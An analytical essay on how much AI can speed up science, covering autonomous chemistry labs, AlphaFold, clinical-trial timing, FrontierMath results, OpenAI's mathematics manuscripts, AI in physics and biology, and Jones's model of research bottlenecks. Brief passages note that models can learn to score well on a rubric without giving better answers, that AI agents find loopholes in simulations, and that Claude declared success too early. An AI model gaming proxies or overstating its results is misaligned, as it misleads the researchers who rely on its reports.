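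The correction settles less than it appears to. It drops the most important claim, that the compounds were new, and it removes much of the disagreement by counting a partly disordered version of a target as a success. Many of the samples also contained large amounts of by-products. Still, a laboratory that makes 36 requested compounds in 17 days is useful even if none of them is new. But the A-Lab's verifier could not distinguish new compounds from known ones, so running the loop faster would have produced more doubtful claims.

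The program that learned from failures produced only six of the 36 successes. The other 30 came from the first recipes, which imitated published ones. Of the 17 targets the laboratory failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. Regrinding the powder and heating it again is a standard remedy, but the A-Lab's program could not choose it. When people did this by hand, they made two more of the targets.

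Scientific American reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams at night, the robots often can't fix it, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed.

### AlphaFold's data

Researchers can sometimes skip an experiment because software predicts its result well enough. The best-known case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Finding a protein's shape by experiment could take months or years.

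AlphaFold was possible because biologists had been doing that slow work for decades and, since 1971, depositing the protein structures they found in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. It held roughly 170,000 structures when DeepMind trained the version that succeeded. The field also had a fair test in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organizers collect structures that laboratories have found but not yet published, so teams can't tune their systems to the answers. Teams predict the shapes from the proteins' sequences alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. In the 2020 contest, many of AlphaFold's predictions were about as accurate as experiments.

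Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, told Scientific American that AlphaFold worked because its dataset was large, relevant and highly curated. He wants to build the same kind of dataset for human disease. That would be considerably harder, because most proteins in the archive have a fairly definite shape that another laboratory can confirm, whereas a drug's effect depends on the dose, the patient, the patient's other illnesses and when researchers measure it. The difference is similar to the one Nelson describes between limes and teaching methods.

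In inorganic chemistry, AI predictions are hard to act on without comparable data on how to make the compounds. AI has identified millions of structures that should be stable, but *From prediction to realization* reports that chemists had made only several hundred of them. In the A-Lab's results, a compound's calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the laboratory managed to make it.

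### From cells to animals to patients

A possible drug has to pass a series of tests, and a different factor limits how fast each can be done. Tests on molecules and cells can go no faster than the chemical reactions and cell growth they depend on, which take hours to days according to Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*.

Animal studies usually take longer. A mouse gestates for about three weeks and matures in another six to eight, so each generation takes two months or more. Breeding a strain with several altered genes takes several generations. The biologist Ran Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that some animal models of disease give a useful result only once the animals are old. For a mouse, that can mean waiting about two years.

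Trials in people come in stages, partly for safety. A small group takes the drug first so that doctors can find a tolerable dose. Doctors then test whether it seems to work in a larger group, and later compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, write that this staged testing can take a decade, and cite an estimate of $2.6 billion to bring one new drug to market.

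In many large trials, the waiting time depends on how often patients die or fall ill. Suppose a trial divides patients equally between a drug and a placebo and records heart attacks. A standard formula gives the number of heart attacks the trial needs:

*d* = 31.4 / (ln *HR*)²

*HR*, the hazard ratio, is the rate of heart attacks with the drug divided by the rate without it. The constant 31.4 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the drug cuts the rate by a quarter, *HR* is 0.75 and the trial needs about 380 heart attacks. If 1,000 patients all enroll on the first day, and each year a tenth of those who haven't yet had a heart attack have one, reaching that number takes about four and a half years.

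AI can't make the heart attacks come sooner, but the formula shows that the trial could end sooner with more patients or a more effective drug. With 4,000 patients, it would reach 380 heart attacks in about 11 months. If the drug halved the heart attack rate instead of cutting it by a quarter, the trial would need only 65 heart attacks, and 1,000 patients would have that many in about eight months at the same overall rate. So AI that found much better drugs could shorten trials a good deal, even if nobody changed how trials work.

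Both approaches have limits. Tomašev and colleagues note that difficulty finding volunteers already delays trials or ends them early, and treatments tailored to small groups of patients would make recruitment harder. New drugs also have to compete with an improving set of existing ones, which makes large effects rarer. The formula also assumes the drug works equally well from the first day. A drug that slows a disease over ten years needs a long trial whatever its size, and so does one that might cause harm years later.

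### When can a faster measurement stand in?

A trial can finish much sooner if an early measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. In HIV treatment, the amount of virus in the blood falls within weeks of starting an effective drug, while AIDS may take years to develop. Regulators accept this measurement as evidence because the virus causes the disease, the drugs work by suppressing it, and patients with little virus in their blood stay healthy.

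Improving a proxy can worsen the outcome it predicts, as happened in heart medicine. After a heart attack, patients with many irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared two of these drugs with a placebo and found that patients who took the drugs died more than twice as often. The drugs did reduce irregular heartbeats, but they also affected the heart in other ways that killed patients.

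A proxy can therefore stand in for an outcome when the treatment works mainly through the proxy and earlier trials have shown that improving the proxy improves the outcome. Those trials have to measure the slow outcome, so a good proxy depends on slow work already done, as AlphaFold did. For a new type of drug or a poorly understood disease, those trials may not have been run yet.

AI could make weak proxies more dangerous. A system that searches millions of molecules for the largest effect on a proxy is more likely to find some that change it through a useless or harmful mechanism, just as a model in training can learn to score well on a rubric without giving better answers. Tomašev and colleagues worry about computer simulations for the same reason, because AI agents are good at finding loopholes in them. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas before an experiment, but not to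 replace it. Researchers can also get ideas from old medical records, but on their own the records show only what happened together under past conditions, and a new treatment changes those conditions.

### Can these loops get much shorter?

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Blekhman disputes this prediction. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls his forecasts radical and accepts that they could easily be wrong. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes his view that the main obstacles are data, the speed of the physical world and the complexity of biology. For research on cells, it proposes running experiments faster and collecting better data.

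OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that autonomous laboratories can remove it. Ginkgo's experience gives this some support, since each round took about a month but the reaction itself took only 20 hours, which leaves plenty of delay to cut. Ginkgo also runs a remote service that lets scientists anywhere submit an experiment, get a price and have robots carry it out. Because the equipment is shared, some plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20 when the laboratory was busy.

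Better instruments can get more information from each experiment. Chemists at the A-Lab know what goes into a furnace and what comes out, but not which reactions happen in between. A new furnace will record these reactions as they occur, so that one run gives a sequence of measurements. In genetics, this kind of progress has already helped cut the cost of reading a human genome by several orders of magnitude. By contrast, Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding that the inflation-adjusted cost per approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite better computer-aided design and faster screening.

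Blekhman argues against expecting a quick speedup, mostly because research involves long waits for other people. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and the application may fail. Ethics committees, biosafety offices and university lawyers each take months, and recruiting patients takes years. He cites Amdahl's law to argue that speeding up reading and forming hypotheses barely helps if they take up only 5 percent of a project.

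Blekhman's best example is a start-up called Capable, which says it can go from drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of its platform's six parts. The company also built its own animal facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganizing the laboratory, which seems right. But the example also weakens his case, because it suggests that a well-funded company can remove many of the delays he lists without any change in biology. Effects that take more than a day to appear would still require longer experiments.

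Laboratories also need people for longer than their publicity may suggest. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns a scientist's goals into instructions for a robot and checks its own work, but still needs an expert. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, compares his laboratory's automation to Waymo's self-driving cars of five years ago.

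Amodei's range amounts to roughly a tenfold speedup. That seems believable for work like Ginkgo's, where most of the time was spent on things other than the reaction. It is much harder to believe for a trial that has to wait for 380 heart attacks. To finish ten times faster, that trial would need about ten times as many patients or a far better drug. Companies have so far reported smaller gains. Roche said in March 2026 that AI had helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 percent faster than conventional methods.

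## How far apart are the fields of research now?

AI has made some of its largest measured gains since 2025 in mathematics. A proof requires no physical experiments, and a computer can sometimes check it from start to finish. In biology, AI systems have proposed ideas that worked in cell cultures, but people still did the laboratory work. Other fields are harder to compare, partly because people test AI differently in each one.

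### Mathematics problems with known answers

The institute Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a large number, which a program can check against the answer key. The hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems.

When the math benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of 48 problems (13 percent), and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98 percent for the company's newest model. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the score at 97.6 percent, or 42 of 43 problems, and reports that Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores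 no longer tell the best models apart.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, which raises the suspicion that its models have learned the answers. If they had, they should do better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 and 55 percent of the 20. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it was the opposite of what cheating would produce.

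Errors in the answer key were a bigger problem. In June 2026, Epoch released a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems, and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. A model can't get credit for a correct answer when the key is wrong, so some of the early scores may have been too low. The errors can't explain the rise from six to 18 solved problems on the same set of 48, but they make the jump from 38 to 98 percent harder to interpret.

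FrontierMath also tests something narrower than research. Its problems already had known answers, and a program checks only the final result, so a model can get credit without a valid proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts on unsolved mathematics problems. The release included 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes results from an unreleased model, which used on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

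OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The published results cover 372 problems, about 9 percent of the total. The model's actual success rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results, or lower, because some of the published results may be wrong or only partial.

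OpenAI supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, for about 42 percent of the manuscripts' main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). These results deserve much more trust than the rest, which people have to check by reading. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the results without Lean proofs may have flaws.

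Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch reports that the company revised 14 more, some to repair a proof and one to fix an outdated citation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the sign error in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

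Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) were withdrawn, and 17 (2.4 percent) were affected in all. These figures are minimums, because hardly anyone could have read much of the collection by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University also expects more errors.

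Human checking will take much longer than the model needed. If the 42 percent figure applies to the 372 problems, about 216 of them lack a formal proof. An expert who needed two weeks for each would take more than eight years to check them all, and few people know enough about any one of these topics to share the work. Unclear writing makes checking even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee writes that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible, and that it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had been the editor.

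Others reacted differently. Infobae reports that Michael Douglas of Harvard called the release the start of a new era, and that another mathematician thought the papers he had looked at cited other people's work better than before. An independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted said the collection answers "hundreds" of open questions, but the group hasn't endorsed the results.

OpenAI had done this more carefully on a smaller scale in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026. All ten results had formal proofs, and people worked with the model to prepare the manuscripts.

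### What a formal proof certifies

People still have something to check even when a proof is written in Lean. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, with a Lean proof, to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each.

Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues then compared the code with the paper and found that the two don't match, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean checked one, and mathematicians studying the paper are trying to follow the other.

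The dispute over the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven, is about what the theorem means. The prize problem asks for a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind modern particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical theory and has a property called a mass gap. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists. OpenAI did not publish the 1,147-page proof but gave it to a committee of five physicists. The committee later released the Lean code with its own validation.

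The physicist Peter Woit of Columbia University accepts that something has been proved, but his post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that it is a weak form of existence, which the official problem statement excludes unless the proof also establishes further properties, such as the mass gap. Woit is openly hostile to OpenAI's publicity, and his post is not an independent review of the proof. But rerunning the Lean code can't settle his objection, because it is about the wording of the problem.

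It's also hard to tell how much of a result came from the AI. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent some $15 million on computing to find a solution. OpenAI denies this. If the $15 million figure is right, a famous problem can cost vastly more than the three hours of ChatGPT Pro that was the average for one collection.

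### Physics and calculation in other fields

In theoretical physics, AI can do much of the calculation, but that is only part of the work. Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, describes in *Vibe physics* how he supervised Claude on a paper in high-energy theory. He says the paper took two weeks instead of the usual year, though this is one project and the year is his own estimate. Claude went through more than 110 drafts, and Schwartz found its work sloppy enough that he needed his expertise to judge whether it was right.

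Schwartz later stopped giving Claude the problems he would give a student and let it look for problems that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how this led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that turn up in many fields. NDTV Profit reports that the work produced 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. In particle physics, the toolkit computed 30 complex integrals, half of which nobody had calculated before. Other projects modelled the life histories of trees, analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and built a database of word stress in 6,072 languages.

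The number of manuscripts doesn't measure how much these fields learned. Schwartz says the connections Claude found were often correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. One ecologist told him that a finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. It took someone who knew the field to see that the research could be not worth doing even when the calculation was right.

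The quality of the checking also varied by field. Researchers can test a new formula for an integral against a numerical estimate, and in particle physics Schwartz can judge the rest himself. He admits that he tends to agree with Claude in unfamiliar fields, so the reliability of those manuscripts depends heavily on the specialists he worked with. His list of Claude's failings includes declaring success too early and being unable to tell which results are interesting, and neither is specific to physics.

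Schwartz wrote both accounts as guest posts on the website of Anthropic, which sells Claude. They describe Claude's faults more openly than most company publications do, but they come from one user and have no comparison group.

### Reproducing published research

The AI Index 2026, Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reports much lower scores on tasks closer to the daily work of science. The best models scored below 20 percent on ReplicationBench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the main results of published astrophysics papers. Its developers divided each paper into tasks with help from the original authors. On PaperArena, which tests agents on questions that require finding and combining evidence from scientific papers, the best system got about 39 percent right.

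The astrophysics score is interesting because the results can be checked against known correct numbers. The data are already digital, so the agent doesn't need an instrument or a slow experiment. But it has to reconstruct a long analysis from a paper that leaves many choices unstated, and one wrong choice near the start can make everything after it wrong.

Both tests used models from 2025, and scores like these can go out of date quickly. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, a leading score was 13 percent about a year before Astra scored 98 percent. If newer models have improved similarly at long analyses, the astrophysics figure may now be far too low.

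AI already does well at a more limited kind of replication work. One of Schwartz's projects used an AI "data editor" to check the replication packages of 4,452 economics papers. A replication package contains the paper's data and code, so the system doesn't have to work out from the text how the study was done.

A quick check also helps only if someone does it. Looking up whether a cited paper exists takes seconds. Yet about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023, according to an audit by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues described by Retraction Watch. The sharpest increase coincided with the spread of AI writing tools.

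### Biology

Two AI systems that propose biological hypotheses appeared in *Nature* in 2026, and both left the laboratory work to people. In Google's Co-Scientist, a scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. The system suggested existing drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Specialists reviewed the suggestions and tested the ones they chose on cancer cells. Some of the drugs slowed the cells' growth.

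Co-Scientist also proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. A team in London had reached the same explanation by experiment but hadn't yet published it. This is a weaker test than the CASP contest, which also uses unpublished results, because the team's earlier papers contained some of the clues and one matching hypothesis isn't enough to estimate how often the system is wrong.

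Robin, an AI system from the research organization FutureHouse, covers more of the research cycle. People chose the disease, dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed helping cells in the retina to clear debris, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments, then Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round, which people also ran. The search led to ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma, which improved the clearing of debris in cell culture. This doesn't show that ripasudil helps patients, and a trial would be slow because the disease progresses over years.

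Even if AI is already good at suggesting what to do in a laboratory, it may not help a beginner do it. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone, and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus research. The core sequence was completed by 5.2 percent of the novices with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it.

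These percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, and a difference of one person is very weak evidence. By a standard approximation, if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The results on individual tasks are more compatible with a benefit. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, though this difference could also be due to chance. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a moderate harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

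The trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants were beginners. Trained biologists might gain much more from AI because they have the manual skills the beginners lacked, or much less because they need less advice. So the result is evidence against a very large effect on novices at that time, but poor evidence about how fast biology as a whole is moving.

### Levels and growth rates

AI can be far behind in one field and still improve there as quickly as in the leading field. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, looked for this pattern in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It converted benchmarks from several domains to a common scale called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

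METR estimated that the best models had time horizons of roughly one to several hours in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and that these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, but they were growing at a similar rate. The horizon for self-driving cars was growing more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

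A gap in current horizons has different consequences from a gap in doubling times. If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, after *t* months it is *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). If computer use is 50 times behind software and both double every four months, computer use needs log₂ 50, or about 5.6, doublings to reach software's present level, which takes about 23 months. The ratio between them stays at 50 and the lag stays at about 23 months. If one domain instead doubles every four months and another every 20, the ratio between them doubles every five months, and the slower one falls further behind.

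METR's figures describe the models of mid-2025, some of its estimates of human working time were rough, and none of its benchmarks covered experiments in a physical laboratory. Its method is still useful because it shows what today's comparisons between mathematics and biology lack. FrontierMath has scores from several dates, but the trial by Hong and colleagues has results from only one, so it can't be used to measure how fast AI's help in the laboratory is improving. Even in mathematics, a percentage score is a poor measure of growth because it can't go above 100, however much the models improve.

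### What the measurements leave out

Benchmarks that are hard to check tend not to become popular, as Wei observed, so comparing fields by benchmark partly compares what people can measure. This can hide real gaps between fields. Suppose that in two fields AI can do 90 percent of the checkable tasks and 30 percent of the others. If 80 percent of tasks are checkable in the first field and 20 percent in the second, AI can do 78 percent of all tasks in the first and 42 percent in the second. On a benchmark made only of checkable tasks, it would score 90 percent in both.

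The selection can also make gaps appear where none exist. AI may be getting much better at choosing research questions or interpreting historical documents, with no score to show it. Yin and colleagues found that training on conversation also improved performance in mathematics, which makes such unmeasured progress at least plausible.

People select problems as well as benchmarks. Schwartz did so openly when he let Claude look for problems that suited it. It's less clear how the problems in OpenAI's manuscripts were chosen. Infobae reports that several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model posed them itself. Solving an open problem that a model chose because it looked solvable is weaker evidence than solving one that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems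 its model failed to solve, which would make the effect of this selection much easier to judge.

I̶n short, scores from different fields don't share a unit.

The gap between mathematics and biology is still too large for measurement alone to explain. A computer checked hundreds of pages of new proofs without any lab work, while every biological result above needed people to run experiments and went no further than cultured cells.

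| Field | Best result | Verifier | Remaining human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, known answers | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Answer key | Writing and correcting problems |
| Mathematics, open problems with Lean proofs | About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release | Proof checker | Checking what the theorem says, explaining the proof |
| Mathematics, open problems without Lean proofs | The other 58% or so | Expert readers | Checking the whole argument |
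| Theoretical physics | A paper in two weeks instead of a year | Schwartz | Supervision, catching errors |
| Other quantitative fields | Manuscripts in 18 fields, including physics | Calculations and specialists | Finding questions that matter |
| Astrophysics replication | Below 20% with 2025 models | Published results | Most of the analysis |
| Biology, hypotheses | Drug candidates that worked in cells | Cell experiments | Choosing goals, all bench work, trials |
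| Biology, novices at the bench | No clear gain with 2025 models | Laboratory tests | All physical work |

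## How much faster can a field go while some of its tasks stay slow?

Many scientists report that AI now gives them more ideas than they can test. Faster thinking still helps a field in this position, but how much it helps depends on the work that stays slow. In late 2026, Google and OpenAI both published studies of how scientists use AI, and the economist Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University has built a model that quantifies the problem.

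### More ideas than tests

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, listed more than 2,600 specialized scientific models such as AlphaFold, and surveyed more than 600 scientists. Nearly half of those scientists used AI every day. They reported saving nearly 7 hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research.

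Saving 7 hours in a 40-hour week means the same work takes 33 hours, so it goes about 1.2 times faster. Checking the AI's output may reduce this gain. In an interview with Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu says that 46 percent of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. If the 7 hours don't already account for that, someone who spends a quarter of them on checking works only about 1.15 times faster.

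A minority of the scientists, about 44 percent, said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the past two years, towards experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Amdahl's law predicts this. But a backlog can also grow because AI makes weak hypotheses easier to produce, or because a laboratory has less money for experiments, and we can't distinguish these causes from the survey.

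Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and its staff come up with 12. If AI doubles that to 24, the laboratory still tests only 10, and its backlog grows faster. It gains only if someone can tell which 10 ideas are best. That can be hard, as Ginkgo found when it couldn't pick out the best designs using a language model's scores.

### Estimates from ChatGPT users

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers, using software to sort more than half a million of their messages by task. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, and scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answer after about a third of their requests.

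The researchers also surveyed 251 of the scientists, who estimated that AI let them work about 1.9 times as fast at the same quality, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026). Of eight kinds of work, research software had the highest estimate, at 2.83 times, and administration the lowest, at 1.35 times. The most common complaint, from 45 percent, was the time it took to check and correct AI's output.

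A speedup of 1.9 is compatible with the 1.2 that follows from Google's survey if the 1.9 applies only to work that scientists do with AI, because a speedup of 1.9 on about 15 hours of work saves about 7 hours.

The scientists surveyed also estimated how long a major discovery that would take ten years without AI would take with it. Half said four to seven years, a speedup of 1.4 to 2.5 times, and another 22 percent said three years or less. That last share was 31 percent in mathematics and statistics, 28 percent in computing and 10 percent in engineering. This order is consistent with larger speedups in fields where results are easier to check, but only 250 people answered, so the figure for a single field may come from a few dozen responses.

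All these speedups are guesses about how long the same work would have taken without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville says people are bad at judging their own productivity, and AI enthusiasts are especially bad at it (许, 2026, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, summarizing a report in *Nature*). Enthusiasts were probably common in both surveys, because OpenAI's participants had applied for the plan and Google recruited its scientists through online panels.

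Company data has different gaps. A log of ChatGPT messages leaves out rival products and everything scientists do away from the screen, so a scientist who spends the day at the bench and then asks for help with one paragraph counts only as a writer. To protect privacy, nobody at OpenAI read the messages to check whether the software had sorted them correctly. Both companies also sell the products they studied, and the three people who wrote the OpenAI study all work for OpenAI, Liao as a paid contractor.

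Even an accurate measure of hours saved would not show how much faster a field advances. Scientists might use the time to write more papers on less important questions, and those in Google's survey reported a shift towards safer questions. 许 reports that Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks that all have to contribute to the result. He argues that AI's effect on a field depends mainly on the share of tasks AI performs, how good it is at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks, which he represents by a number, *θ* (theta).

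*θ* determines how the speeds of the tasks are averaged. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, both done at speed 1, and one of them becomes 100 times faster. With an ordinary average (*θ* = 1), the overall speed rises to 50.5. With a geometric average (*θ* = 0), it rises to 10. With a harmonic average (*θ* = −1), it rises to only 1.98, and it can never pass 2 however fast the improved task becomes. The lower *θ* is, the more the slow task limits the overall speed. Economists often use the elasticity of substitution instead, which equals 1/(1 − *θ*), or one half when *θ* is −1.

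In the model, a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between people and machines in whatever way gives the fastest progress. "Machines" includes microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. If machines both improve and take over some of people's tasks, the rate of progress is multiplied at first by

*G* = [*λ*^(−*b*) × *s* × (1 − *ρ*(1 − *γ*))/*γ* + *ρ*(1 − *s*)]^(−1/*b*)

The symbols mean:

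- *λ* (lambda): how many times better machines become, on average, at the tasks they do.
- *γ* (gamma): the share of all research tasks that machines do at the start.
- *ρ* (rho): the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards.
- *s*: the share of research spending that goes to machines at the start.
- *b*: the strength of bottlenecks in another form, equal to *θ*/(*θ* − 1).

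The first part in the square brackets is the cost of the work machines do, and the second is the cost of the work left to people. Better machines shrink only the first part.

### Two fields with the same AI

In two hypothetical fields, machines do half of the tasks and account for a third of spending, and *θ* is −1. Jones often sets this share, *s*, at a third because official statistics put labour at about two-thirds of research spending. In both fields machines become 100 times better. The only difference is that AI takes over 90 percent of the human tasks in one field, which might resemble mathematics, and 25 percent in the other, which might be a laboratory science.

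With *θ* at −1, *b* is one half, so *λ*^(−*b*) is 1/√100, or 0.1. In the mathematical field, *ρ* is 0.1. The machine part is 0.1 × 1/3 × 0.95/0.5, or about 0.063, and the human part is 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.067. They add up to 0.13, and raising this to the power −2 gives a gain of about 59 times.

In the laboratory field, *ρ* is 0.75. The machine part is about 0.042 and the human part is 0.5, which add up to 0.542 and give a gain of about 3.4 times. If AI had unlimited ability, the machine part would vanish in both fields, and the gain would be 4 times in the laboratory field and 225 times in the other.

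The same formula gives these gains for other cases:

| Share of human tasks AI takes over | Machines no better | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | No limit |

The field can't get more than 2.25 times faster if machines improve but take over no new tasks, or if they take over every task but are no better than today's. Larger gains require both better machines and more automation. For the laboratory field, taking over another quarter of the human tasks would double the gain from 3.4 to 6.8, while making AI unlimited would raise it only to 4. Jones concludes that the breadth of what AI can do matters more than extreme ability at a narrow set of tasks. In this example, a tenfold speedup, his threshold for calling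 AI transformative, would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks.

The 90 and 25 percent figures are only illustrations. Jones suggests estimating the real shares from benchmarks that break research into small tasks. PaperBench, for example, divides the replication of 20 machine learning papers into 8,316 tasks, and the best AI he cites from 2025 could do 21 percent of them. This kind of count leaves out choosing what to study.

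Benchmark averages can also mislead when one mistake ruins a project. Unless someone can find the mistakes easily, a score of 95 percent doesn't mean AI has taken over 95 percent of the work.

### Why the limit is 225 and not 15

Amdahl's law, which also uses a harmonic average, would give a much smaller limit for the mathematical field. When *θ* is −1 and the laboratory spends its money optimally, each group of tasks has the same share of the time as it has of the spending, so human tasks take two-thirds of the time. If AI does all the machine tasks and 90 percent of the human tasks instantly, the remaining work takes a tenth of that two-thirds, or one-fifteenth of the original time, so the field goes 15 times faster.

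The rest of the gain comes from moving money. AI of unlimited ability costs almost nothing per task, so the whole budget can go to people working on the remaining tasks. Each of these tasks then gets 15 times as much labour as before and, under the model's assumptions, goes 15 times faster. Multiplying this by the earlier 15-fold gain gives 225. In the laboratory field, the same reasoning gives 2 × 2 = 4.

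This assumption is reasonable for writing or for reading proofs, where more people can divide up the work. It fails for a two-week cell culture when each result guides the next attempt, because extra staff can't make the cells grow faster. The extra staff may also lack the skills, since people who used to write code can't immediately take over animal experiments. If extra people added nothing, the limits would be 15 and 2. Many fields probably fall between these limits and Jones's.

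The formula also overstates the gains from equipment, because it assumes that all machines improve by the same multiple on average, and better AI doesn't make a centrifuge spin faster. In a separate calculation, Jones finds that progress would be 2.25 times faster if AI became infinitely good at everything machines already do and took over nothing else. It would be only 1.44 times faster if AI could do just half of those machine tasks and the rest stayed as they are.

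If the same restriction applies to the two fields, half of the original machine spending, or one-sixth of the budget, doesn't benefit from AI's improvement. With AI 100 times better, the gain falls from 59 to about 13 in the mathematical field and from 3.4 to about 2.1 in the laboratory field. With unlimited AI, the gains are about 18 and 2.25. Mathematics uses little equipment of this kind, so its real gain should be closer to the figures without the restriction. The figures with the restriction are more believable for drug development or particle physics.

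### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value of −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated *θ* separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how a research team's results varied with its members. *θ* was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field.

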